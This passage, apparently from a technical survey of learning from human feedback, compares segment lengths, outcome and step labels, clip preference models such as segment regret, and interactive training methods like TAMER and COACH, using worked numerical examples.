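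The position of this minimum is only a rough guide, because it comes from a lower bound for hard problems, and Du and colleagues focused on the exponential without trying to make every other factor exact. The asymmetry around the minimum is more reliable. Making segments too short wastes a moderate number of judgments, but making them too long can make learning impossible.

### Larger problems and unequal segments

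Du and colleagues' bounds grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful for a robot with a camera. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to problems where each step is described by $d$ known features. Rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear in those features, so what the learner finds out about one step carries over to similar ones.

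Under binary feedback, the upper bound still contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, and a lower bound matches it. Under sum feedback, the upper and lower bounds are both about $d\sqrt{HK}$ and still don't depend on $m$. These results assume that the learner knows how its actions change the state. Having to learn this adds terms but does not change how the bounds depend on $m$.

Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose the cuts in each episode, for binary feedback. One might hope to cut where the features show something interesting. In their bound, however, the features affect regret only through logarithms, and equal segments do best. A segment of $\ell$ steps contributes

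$$e^{\ell r_{\max}}+e^{-\ell r_{\max}}+2$$

to a sum under a square root. For $r_{\max}=0.5$, twenty segments of five steps add up to 285. Ten segments of two steps and ten of eight also cover 100 steps, but they add up to 617, because the long segments lose more than the short ones gain.

This result is about an upper bound, so a tighter analysis might still find some benefit in choosing the cuts. The model also doesn't account for how easily people can judge different segments. They may find it easier to judge one complete shirt than five arbitrary seconds of arm movement.

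Learning from whole-episode labels relies on the learner seeing its own steps. Liu and colleagues cite work by Zhuo and colleagues (2026) on learners that see the total reward but not the states and actions that led to it. In the worst case, these learners' regret grows exponentially with episode length.

### Outcome labels with good coverage

For language models, the choice is between outcome supervision, which labels only the final result, and process supervision, which labels each step. Process supervision has done better in some experiments on maths problems. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked whether outcome labels are inherently less informative or whether algorithms make poor use of them.

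Their learner has a fixed set of $N$ episodes from an earlier policy and cannot experiment. Each episode has one label, its total reward. The learner fits step rewards whose sums match these totals, then passes them to an ordinary algorithm that expects a reward for each step. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted rewards predict the return of any policy $\pi$ with an error of at most the order of

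$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is the largest ratio, over all steps, of how often the new policy takes a step to how often that step appears in the data.

The ratio $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ concerns single steps. Suppose an episode has ten steps with two options at each, and the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. At each step, the first option is twice as common under the new policy, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}=2$. The complete sequence of ten first options is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as common. Earlier analyses of learning from whole-episode comparisons mostly used the ratio for complete sequences, which can grow exponentially with episode length.

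The smaller ratio is enough, which is surprising because errors in step rewards can cancel in the totals. In their proof, Jia and colleagues consider a state that many recorded episodes pass through. What happens after that state does not depend on how the episode got there. If the errors before it varied a lot, the later errors could not adjust to cancel them, and the totals would be wrong. So if the totals are accurate, the accumulated error must be nearly constant at every well-visited state. A new policy that visits the same states picks up nearly the same errors, which still cancel. This argument doesn't cover the robot that drops the shirt and grips it again, because that robot takes a step that never appears in the data, which makes $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ infinite.

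Jia and colleagues also extend the result to comparisons of whole episodes. The bound then contains $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total, so the flat ends of the logistic curve affect the bound again.

In a second theorem, Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward (a reward for each step) when nobody has labelled the steps. This works because adding up the policy's advantages along another policy's episodes gives the difference between the two policies' expected returns. An action's Q-value, which is the expected return from that point on, may not work as a process reward. Suppose that one route earns 3 immediately and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and 2 at the next step. The Q-values are 3 and 0 along the first route, and 2 and 2 along the second. They add up to 3 and 4, so the second route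 looks better even though it earns less, because its reward of 2 is counted twice.

These theorems assume data with good coverage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that have to collect their own data, and proves that outcome labels still suffice. The learner needs about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, where $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate functions and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the coverage that the best possible data set would provide. It has to fit its rewards and values together. A simpler design that fits a reward model first and explores afterwards can get stuck in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the reward model.

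### Results that favour step labels

Chen and colleagues also found that outcome labels can be far worse than step labels even when episodes have only two steps. In their example, the reward depends on $d$ features through a generalised linear function, and the learner already knows how actions change the state. The learner needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$ with outcome labels, but only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ with step labels. Their positive theorem still holds, so this example must violate one of its conditions.

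Two papers from 2026 argue for step labels in long chains. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, treats a chain of reasoning like a production line with one inspection at the end, and asks how many outcomes it takes to tell whether step $t$ was valid. Each later step blurs the evidence, because good and bad intermediate results can lead to the same place. If at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference survives each step, then the number of outcomes needed is at least

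$$n\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta^2$ is the difference immediately after step $t$ and $\epsilon$ the permitted rate of error. Suppose that every line of a solution has a 5% chance of repairing a faulty argument and a 5% chance of spoiling a sound one. Then $\eta=0.81$. With six lines still to come, the blurring multiplies the requirement by 3.5. With 100 lines to come, it multiplies it by about 1.4 billion.

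Solving the formula for distance gives a critical horizon, the furthest distance at which a given number of outcomes can reveal anything. With $\eta=0.9$ and $\Delta^2=0.1$, the horizon for a million outcomes is about 110 steps, and doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven. Emadi's main tests of the decay used artificial chains with chosen values of $\eta$, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how quickly evidence fades in a language model.

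Sampling several continuations of the same partial solution helps only up to a point. If their results have a correlation of $\rho$, then any number of them is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent results. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and the value of extra continuations levelled off at the equivalent of 2.2 independent results. This limit applies when a learner pools results over many problems. For a single partial solution, more independent continuations keep improving the estimate of its chance of success.

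With intermediate checks, evidence passes through fewer steps before it reaches a label. Emadi proves that equal spacing is best in the worst case when every step blurs the evidence equally. Liu and colleagues also favour equal segments, but by a different argument. If some steps blur the evidence more, the checks should be closer together there. The labelling cost is lopsided in the same way as for binary segments. For 100 steps at $\eta=0.9$, having only the final label multiplies the required number of chains by about 38,000. Nine intermediate checks reduce this factor to 2.9. Even if each check counts as a full label, the total number of labels falls by a factor of about 1,300.

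The other argument comes from Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026). Guo states that a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of $n$ steps reaches the right answer, needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many chains when trained on outcome labels as when trained on step labels. For 20 steps, that is 6.7 times as many. The claimed gap exists only if different systems can reach the same answers by different intermediate steps, a condition Guo calls chain non-redundancy.

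The bounds in the thesis do not establish this factor. With $T$ chains, the error is at most a constant times $n\ln(T/n)/T$ under process supervision and at least a constant times $n\ln(T)/T$ under outcome supervision. For $T=10{,}000$ and $n=20$, the second expression is only 1.5 times the first. In Guo's experiment, which doesn't depend on the proof, outcome labels required 4.8 times as many chains on a set of competition maths problems. The chains averaged 14.3 steps, so process supervision took about three times as many judgments, though judging one step may be quicker than judging a whole chain.

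### Whether the results conflict

The results differ in what the learner has to achieve and in what a step label means.

| Result | The learner's task | Meaning of a step label | Main condition | Advantage of step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Find a policy with a high return | The step's share of the return | The data cover the steps that the policy takes | At most polynomial in $H$ |
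| Chen and colleagues, two-step problem | Find a policy with a high return | The step's share of the return | A particular reward with $d$ features | Exponential in $d$ |
| Emadi | Tell whether an early step was valid | Valid or invalid | Every step blurs the evidence | Exponential in the distance to the outcome |
| Guo | Judge whether a chain reaches the right answer | Correct or incorrect | Chain non-redundancy | About $n/\ln n$, without an adequate proof |

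Emadi's result is compatible with that of Jia and colleagues even when coverage is good. Emadi explains the disagreement by saying that coverage worsens exponentially in long chains, which puts them outside the earlier theorem. That is true of some chains, but in the example with 5% chances of repair and damage, sound and faulty states both come up regularly, so the data can cover them. After 100 more lines, an early mistake changes the chance of success by only 0.003 percentage points, so outcome labels cannot reveal it. Missing the mistake barely lowers the success rate, but step labels are necessary if the learner has to produce valid reasoning.

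Now suppose that mistakes are never repaired, so one bad line ruins the answer. If each line is right 99% of the time, a 100-line solution with a correct first line succeeds about 37% of the time, and one with a faulty first line never does, so a handful of outcomes is enough to tell them apart. At 90% per line, only one solution in 38,000 succeeds, so nearly every outcome label is "wrong" and the data has very poor coverage of successful solutions. According to Jia and colleagues, learners with step labels also fail in the worst case when a fixed data set has poor coverage. But step labels are useful to a learner that can produce new solutions, because it can learn from the correct lines of failed attempts.

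Even if Guo's proof were sound, the separation would not contradict Jia and colleagues' result, as Guo notes, because $n/\ln n$ is smaller than the polynomial factors that the result allows. Those factors are too large to ignore in practice. For episodes of $H$ steps, the bound lets the required number of episodes grow as $H^3$, which is 1,000 for ten steps and a million for 100. Jia and colleagues leave open whether such factors are necessary. Their result rules out an exponential increase in the number of episodes needed with outcome labels, but it doesn't show that outcome labels are cheaper.

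Coverage is the most doubtful condition for language models. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is a step, the state contains all the text so far, so covering single steps amounts to covering whole answers. If a new policy makes every token of a 23,000-token solution just 1% more likely, the whole solution becomes about $10^{99}$ times as likely, and the bound is useless. Treating differently worded solutions with the same content as one state would improve coverage if the wording doesn't affect what the model does next. Outcome labels can still work when the theorem doesn't apply. DeepSeek-R1 learned to write solutions of this length from checks of the final answer alone.

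## Choosing the length of the clips people compare

Longer clips take longer to watch, so the number of labels alone doesn't show how much time people spent judging. Christiano and colleagues chose clips of one to two seconds after seeing how long their labellers took. Researchers have since asked what people mean when they prefer one short clip to another, and whether a system that learns from clips can safely use its scores for single steps.

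### One to two seconds

Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, averaging 3 to 5 seconds per answer. Each robotics task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game used 5,500, so a training run needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. With 700 labels, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Teaching a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task for which it is hard to write a reward function, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

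Christiano and colleagues repeated the robotics experiments with clips one frame long to find out whether longer clips were better than single moments. A program supplied 700 labels per task, always choosing the frame with the higher true reward. The robots did much worse, and matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. This is because comparing two frames provides less information than comparing two longer clips, not because people misread still images, since a program did the judging.

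One reason to expect this is that single frames often tie. In games where points are rare, two frames picked at random will usually both be worth nothing, so an honest judge has to call them equal. Christiano and colleagues did not try single frames on Atari, where the reward model needs several frames at once, but they noted that using clips kept ties from making up a large majority of their labels.

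Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips generally helped significantly more per clip and significantly less per frame. People needed a while to work out what was happening in a very short clip, so shortening it further saved them no time. Above a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

An invented example shows why the rule makes sense. Suppose any clip of up to 1.5 seconds takes 3 seconds to judge, and a longer clip takes twice its own length. Clips of 1.5 seconds then make the best use of the labeller's time. They show three times as much behaviour as half-second clips and take no longer to judge. A 6-second clip takes four times as long to judge as a 1.5-second one, but its label is less than four times as useful because longer clips help less per frame.

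The rule leaves out how often people judge wrongly. On the Atari game Qbert, the system trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing. With simulated labels, the system eventually performed nearly as well as one trained on the true score, so the clips held enough information for a judge who understood them. This fits their suspicion, although they ran each game only once with human labels. Short clips are also more likely to look alike, which makes labelling errors more common.

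In 2012 and 2014, Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues later asked people to compare clips, and collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. Their tasks were also much harder, with dozens of moving parts where the earlier robots had at most four. Because the tasks differed so much, the experiments can't show which kind of label teaches more per minute, but they do show that clips made it practical to collect far more labels.

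### What a preference for a clip means

A clip starts and stops in the middle of the action, so the labeller has to decide whether to consider the situation it begins with and the one it leads to. The usual formula, which adds up the rewards within each clip, assumes that people ignore both.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to hit the wall when the clip starts but escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

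They propose that people judge a clip by its *segment regret*, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. If actions have predictable results, the segment regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_{t} r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of a state if the policy makes the best possible decisions from then on. The formula takes the best return available at the start of the clip, then subtracts what the clip earned and the best return still available at the end. The table applies it to the car, with made-up rewards of −1 for a scrape and −50 for a crash.

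| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best return available at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward during the clip (partial return) | 0 | −1 |
| Best return available at the end | −50 | 0 |
| Segment regret | 50 | 0 |

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the car heading for the wall if they judge by partial return, but practically everyone will prefer the escape if they judge by segment regret.

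The two rules also differ in a task where every step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, but the steps away have higher regret. Partial return also fails to separate good play from bad in most segments of chess or football, because nearly all the reward comes at the end. If actions can have random results, segment regret is the negated sum of the actions' advantages under the best policy, so a labeller who follows it won't favour a foolish gamble because it happened to succeed.

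The rules agree when two complete episodes have predictable results and the same starting point. Both episodes have the same best possible return at the start and no reward left to earn at the end, so only the rewards in between can differ. How people interpret a clip therefore matters most when clips are short.

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test the rules on people. A van on a 10 × 10 grid earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 or 2 on each move, depending on the road. Participants learned these rewards as sums of money and played the game before comparing clips of three moves. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for failing a comprehension test and 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable answers.

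Segment regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. The average loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.573 for segment regret, 0.620 for partial return and 0.693 for guessing. These improvements are modest, since a loss of 0.573 corresponds to giving a person's actual answer a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for partial return.

The researchers also fitted a more flexible rule with a separate weight for each part of the regret formula, and it reached a loss of 0.548. The table compares its weights, scaled so that the reward in the clip has a weight of 1, with those of the fixed rules. One fixed rule, *expected return*, counts the reward in the clip and the best return still available at the clip's end.

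| Rule | Value at the start | Reward in the clip | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Segment regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

Partial return leaves out the start and end of the clip, but people gave the end almost as much weight as the reward in the clip, and the start about half as much.

Both rules produced near-optimal policies for the delivery game when there were many human labels, but segment regret did so more often when there were few. The participants knew the exact rewards and had passed a test on them, so their answers may have been more consistent than those of ordinary labellers. The game was also small enough for a computer to work out the best return from every position. On larger tasks, the learner has to estimate these returns, which makes segment regret harder to use.

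### What very short clips leave out

Knox and colleagues also proved that if people followed the segment regret rule exactly and answered unlimited comparisons, their answers would always reveal a reward function with the correct optimal policies, whatever the length of the clips. Partial return gives no such guarantee. Apart from the undetermined constant, its main weakness with one-step clips is that the comparisons carry no information about the discount factor.

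Suppose the laundry robot can either fold a shirt now for a reward of 1, or spend five steps heating an iron and then earn 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth $3\times0.9^5\approx1.77$, so the robot should heat the iron. With a factor of 0.7, it is worth about 0.50, so the robot should fold the shirt now. Comparisons of single steps can show that a reward of 3 is better than a reward of 1, but not how long it is worth waiting for. Comparisons of clips that include the wait can show this. Designers can avoid the problem by choosing the discount factor themselves, as earlier work on identifiability assumed, but then the people giving the labels can't influence it.

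Partial return has another problem when people's answers are perfectly consistent. Suppose a gamble has even odds of losing 10 or winning some amount, and a safe option is worth 0. People who judge by partial return will prefer the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss. They will give the same answers whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worthwhile only if the win is worth 11. Inconsistent answers are more informative because people disagree more often when two rewards are close. Segment regret avoids the problem because it compares the decisions to gamble or play safe rather than their results.

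To see how clip length matters with limited data, Knox and colleagues ran simulations in 30 small grid worlds, with clips of 1 to 20 random steps and between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. They used each rule both to generate labels and to learn from them. Longer clips clearly helped under partial return. The correlation between clip length and success averaged 0.80 when the simulated judge was perfectly consistent and 0.51 when it was noisy. Under segment regret, the correlation was 0.25 with a consistent judge, which was not statistically significant, and 0.47 with a noisy one, though the improvement in the noisy case was small. Segment regret generally did better with short clips, but the two rules did about equally well at 20 steps.

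This experiment held the number of comparisons fixed, so a judge comparing 20-step clips saw 20 times as much behaviour as a judge comparing single steps. The result agrees with the earlier finding that longer clips help more per clip, but it can't show whether they are worth the extra time.

### Teaching people the rule a system assumes

Researchers can also reduce a mismatch between people and the assumed rule by trying to change how people express their preferences, without changing what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026) describes experiments with three ways of doing this.

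In one experiment, people followed the chosen rule closely when the screen showed each clip's partial return or segment regret. This was only a proof of concept, because anyone who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function and wouldn't need the labels. Training people in a rule beforehand worked about as well, and it is practical in real projects. But the training did not carry over reliably when people had to apply the rule in a new setting. The researchers suspect that the longer session tired people out.

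Rewording the question is the easiest method, but it had the weakest effect. It moved people towards the intended rule, but the change was statistically significant only for some rules in some settings. A project that depends on a particular rule should probably train its labellers on the task.

Instructions also need to cover lucky outcomes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* gives an example in which a van enters a tunnel that leads to a random exit, and one of the exits has a sheep on it. The van may come out next to its destination. Someone who judges results will prefer that clip, while someone who judges decisions will prefer one where the van took the sensible road. Both are reasonable ways to answer "Which is better?", but they teach the robot different lessons about whether to enter the tunnel.

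### The cost of guessing what happens next

Judging by segment regret requires people to know how well the best possible policy would do, which may be unrealistic for a complicated robot. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes an easier task, in which the labeller adds up the reward in a clip and then guesses how well the current policy would do from there. This is close to the expected-return rule, except that the labeller only has to extrapolate from the behaviour on screen. It does not take the clip's starting state into account. In the delivery game, people gave the starting state about half the weight that segment regret assigns to it, which puts them roughly midway between segment regret and a rule that ignores the starting state.

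SP3O is a training algorithm without a reward model. It collects several votes on each pair of clips and converts the split into a difference in score. For example, if 73% of the votes go to one clip, its score is higher by 1. The algorithm then uses that difference to adjust the probabilities of the actions in the clips.

Assmus and colleagues used the same assumption to analyse clip length. Suppose the judge watches $N$ steps in total before each update, in clips of $L$ steps, and each step has a reward between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

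$$\frac{\sqrt{L\,\ln(2/\delta)/N}}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The left-hand term is the error from having a limited number of clips. It grows with $L$ because longer clips mean fewer of them for the same amount of watching. The right-hand term comes from the judge's guess about the future, which is wrong by at most $\nu$. It shrinks with $L$ because the guess covers only what happens from the last step of the clip onwards, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives that less weight when the clip is longer.

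The table uses $\gamma=0.9$, $N=100{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\nu=2$. The highest possible value of a policy is then 10.

| Steps per clip $L$ | Error from limited clips | Error from the guess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | 2.000 | 2.061 |
| 20 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.542 |
| 35 | 0.359 | 0.056 | 0.415 |
| 100 | 0.607 | 0.000 | 0.607 |

When people judge single steps, almost all the error comes from the guess, and watching more steps would not reduce it. The guess adds little error with 100-step clips, but there are too few clips. Total error is lowest with 36-step clips. The best length falls to 23 steps if the judge can watch only 10,000 steps and rises to 49 with a million, so it grows only slowly as the judge watches more.

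These lengths are not recommendations, because the formula is an upper bound and assumes an idealised judge who adds up the reward in a clip perfectly and whose guess is equally unreliable for clips of every length. Real people might guess worse after a very short clip, which would favour longer clips, or lose track during a long one, which would favour shorter clips. The analysis also measures effort by steps watched, but Christiano and colleagues found that shortening clips that are already very short saves no time.

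Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots, with clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps. They compared it with three algorithms that learn from whole trajectories. The judge was always a program that knew the true reward. As episodes got longer, SP3O's reward per step rose for two of the robots and stayed level for the third. The other algorithms mostly stayed level or got worse, although one improved on one robot. At the longest episodes, SP3O beat all three other algorithms on each robot with at least one of its clip lengths.

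The simulated judge had an advantage over a person because it based its guess about the future on the rewards that the robot went on to earn after the clip. A clip label therefore contained information about behaviour outside the clip, even though the researchers had matched the number of steps shown. The judge also voted 50 times on each pair. With 1,000-step episodes and 20-step clips, there are 2,250 pairs per update, which comes to more than 11 million votes over a full run of 100 updates. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain.

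Another experiment, with a simulated running robot, varied both the clip length and the budget, meaning the number of steps the judge could watch. The lengths ranged from 5 to 40 steps, and the largest of the six budgets was 32 times the smallest. The best length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts. The results are averages over 4,000 runs, which suggests that the differences between neighbouring lengths were small.

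They also trained a language model with 6 billion parameters to write less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while the two rival methods compared whole continuations of a prompt. The comparisons came from an automatic toxicity classifier. With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O did better than one rival and about as well as the other. With 128 and 256 tokens, it reduced toxicity sooner, while both rivals became slower. Longer continuations contain more sentences, so SP3O got more comparisons from the same amount of text. Toxicity is a favourable case for short segments, because a classifier can usually recognise an insult without the rest of the answer.

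### Learning from clips and acting on steps

Most systems that learn from clips then score single steps, and those scores can be wrong even when the model ranks every clip correctly. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that these errors arise partly because the systems train a model on whole clips but use it to judge single steps.

PAWS learns advantages from comparisons of clips, much as segment regret would suggest, but never relies on the score of a single step. It has a fixed collection of recorded clips, and it trains the policy to imitate them, with more weight on the better ones. The policy's parameters $\theta$ maximise

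$$\sum_{\tau}\ \sum_{(s_t,a_t)\in\tau}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right)\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the total score of clip $\tau$. Every action in a clip gets the same weight. The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the policy favours the best clips.

Suppose the three steps of a clip deserve scores of 1, 1 and 0, but the model gives them 3, −2 and 1. The total is 2 either way, so comparing clips cannot reveal the mistake. With $\lambda=1$, a method that weights each step by its own score gives them weights of about 20, 0.14 and 2.7. It imitates the first step almost 150 times as strongly as the second, which was just as good. PAWS uses only the total, so it gives all three steps a weight of 7.4. This overrates the third step, but the labels did help to determine the total.

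Taranovic and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. They cut recordings of four policies, ranging from poor to expert, into clips of 64 steps and used the expert policy as the judge. The table gives average success rates, with a range where the researchers tried two designs for the scoring model. The strongest competing method was Preference Transformer, which also learns from clips.

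| Comparisons | Imitation without labels | Each step weighted separately | Preference Transformer | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 40–44% | 50% | 51–52% |
| 500 | 57% | 63–67% | 74% | 78% |

With 50 comparisons, weighting steps separately was worse than ignoring the labels. PAWS was clearly better than weighting steps separately at both budgets, but with 50 comparisons it was only slightly ahead of Preference Transformer.

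Two further experiments varied the length of the clips. In the first, the researchers used more comparisons for shorter clips, so that the judge always saw about the same number of steps. When they weighted steps separately, success fell sharply as clips grew from one step to about 16 and stayed low after that, while PAWS was much more stable. In the second, they trained the scoring model on 64-step clips and then cut the clips into shorter pieces for the policy update. Success fell from 78.2% with 64-step pieces to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The scoring model was the same each time, so the fall must come from how the update used its scores.

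At a length of one step, the two approaches are identical, so the mismatch disappears. But single steps aren't necessarily the best choice for people. The expert policy could judge a single action without context, which people often cannot do, and matching the 10,000 pairs of 64-step clips would take about 640,000 pairs of single steps.

Taranovic and colleagues also collected labels from ten people, who each made 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. In the door-opening task, the two versions of PAWS succeeded 86% and 82% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 74% for imitation without labels. In the button-pressing task, PAWS succeeded 56% to 57% of the time and Preference Transformer 55%, a difference well within the margin of error. PAWS therefore seems to work with human labels, but two tasks are too few to say how large the benefit usually is.

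PAWS avoids bad step scores but does not produce good ones. When the researchers compared how the trained policies and the expert ranked the actions in a clip, the average rank correlation was 0.22 for PAWS and 0.05 for separate weighting, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Equal weights suit recordings in which each clip is good or bad throughout, which is likely when a clip comes from a single policy of steady quality. If a clip mixes good and bad actions, PAWS imitates both equally, and Taranovic and colleagues expect weighting single steps to work better in that case.

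## Judging single states and actions

Scoring single actions avoids the need to divide a clip's label among its steps. But a robot may act several times a second, faster than anyone can react, and the labeller has to judge each action before seeing what it leads to. Researchers also disagree about what people mean when they praise an action.

### Pressing a key during play

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) designed TAMER so that people who cannot program could train an agent. The trainer watches the agent play and presses one key for praise or another for punishment. The agent always picks the action its model predicts will get the best feedback, and ignores feedback it might get later. Knox and Stone argued that it can do this because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. The agent also doesn't need to try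 random actions, because the trainer keeps punishing a bad move until the model predicts better feedback for another move.

In their Tetris experiment, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. TAMER therefore spread each key press over recent steps, in proportion to the chance that the trainer was reacting to each one. For Mountain Car, it assumed that reaction times were evenly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a key press arrives just as a step ends, the credit works out like this:

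| Time of the step before the key press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 37.5% |

The model then moves its weighted average prediction for these steps towards the trainer's feedback. A label meant for one action therefore still leaves a small credit assignment problem, and the model needs more key presses to separate the three actions. It learns nothing when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

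In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, step feedback helped agents improve very quickly at first but limited how well they eventually played. Nine people trained agents, and after two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. The other learning methods listed for comparison cleared five lines or fewer at that point. The best of those methods eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, but only after 3,000 games. The trainers were told to expect about 15 minutes of training, and most stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

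The Mountain Car results were less dramatic. Agents with human trainers did better than two versions of a standard learning algorithm for the first five episodes, and then the better version caught up. Agents with the five best of the 19 trainers consistently beat both versions, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the better version.

A trainer's skill at the task doesn't have to limit the agent's. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, in which the agent played better than its trainers.

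### Praise that depends on the learner

TAMER assumes that an action in a given state deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain green squares, and they rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. For two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a needlessly long detour around them, and a "good" dog took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table shows how people rated the first step of that round and what two theories predict.

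| | Dog had been bad | Dog had been alright | Dog had been good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard, as TAMER assumes | Same rating | Same rating | Same rating |
| Advantage over the dog's usual behaviour | Positive | Zero | Negative |
| Average human rating | +9.8 | −18.3 | −10.8 |

People praised the step if the dog had been bad and punished it otherwise, so they were not using a fixed standard. But their ratings don't match the advantage exactly, because they punished the alright dog for repeating its usual detour even though it had done no worse than before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends this work to neural networks, describes feedback as comparing recent behaviour with what the trainer wants. That explains why people punished the alright dog but not why they praised the bad one. People may have been judging each dog partly against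 its past behaviour and partly against the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH on the theory that feedback is an advantage. In its basic form, the trainer's feedback $f_t$ directly updates the policy:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, without a reward model. If the agent already takes the right action every time, that action's advantage is zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without changing the agent's behavior. COACH's average update also stays the same if a generous trainer adds the same amount of praise to every action possible in a state.

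In one test, COACH trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applied feedback to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and gave less credit to actions further back. With ordinary praise or punishment, the credit fell by about 79% for each second further back, but with a special +4 button it fell by only about 17% for each minute. The trainer could therefore choose a button to label either the last moment or a long segment.

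One of the researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that combined skills. It also forgot things it had learned. Suppose many quick key presses have taught TAMER to predict feedback of 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. If the robot correctly stays still and the trainer presses the praise key once, the prediction for staying still moves towards 1. It can drop below the prediction for moving forward, so that the robot moves forward instead. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect consistently on the real robot. The comparison favoured COACH, though, because the trainer knew the algorithm and used teaching methods that suited it.

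Feedback can also be a simple verdict on whether an action was right. Zhang and colleagues describe a method called Advise, which assumes that people give the correct verdict with probability $C$. If an action has $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, Advise gives it a probability of

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

before combining it with other information. For $C=0.8$, one extra "right" label gives 80% and two give 94%. Which method works best depends on what people mean. In simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues report, whether the algorithms converged depended critically on whether the feedback had the meaning they assumed.

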